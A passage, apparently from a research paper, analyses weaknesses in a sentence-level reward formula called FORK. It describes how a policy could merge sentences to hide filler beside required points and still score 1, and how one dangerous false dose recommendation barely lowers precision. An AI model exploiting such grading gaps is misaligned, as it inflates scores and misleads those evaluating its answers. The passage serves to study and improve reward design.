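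Judging from the formula, a policy might also learn to pack more into each sentence, though the experiments did not observe this. If D combined its sixteen sentences into four long ones, each stating a required point followed by filler, all four could count as needed and D would score 1. The limewater answer has this form, with an unneeded clause attached to a needed statement. Consistent with this, in the version where the judge decided directly what was needed, using whole lines as units instead of sentences raised the average length from 4,312 to 5,775 characters. The fact check limits packing somewhat, because one false claim makes the whole sentence count as incorrect.

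FORK also penalises every false sentence equally. If one sentence in a twenty-sentence medical answer recommends a dangerous dose and the other nineteen are needed and correct, precision is still 0.95. A ProRubric failure clause could remove the credit for a whole group of criteria, but only if it covers that error.
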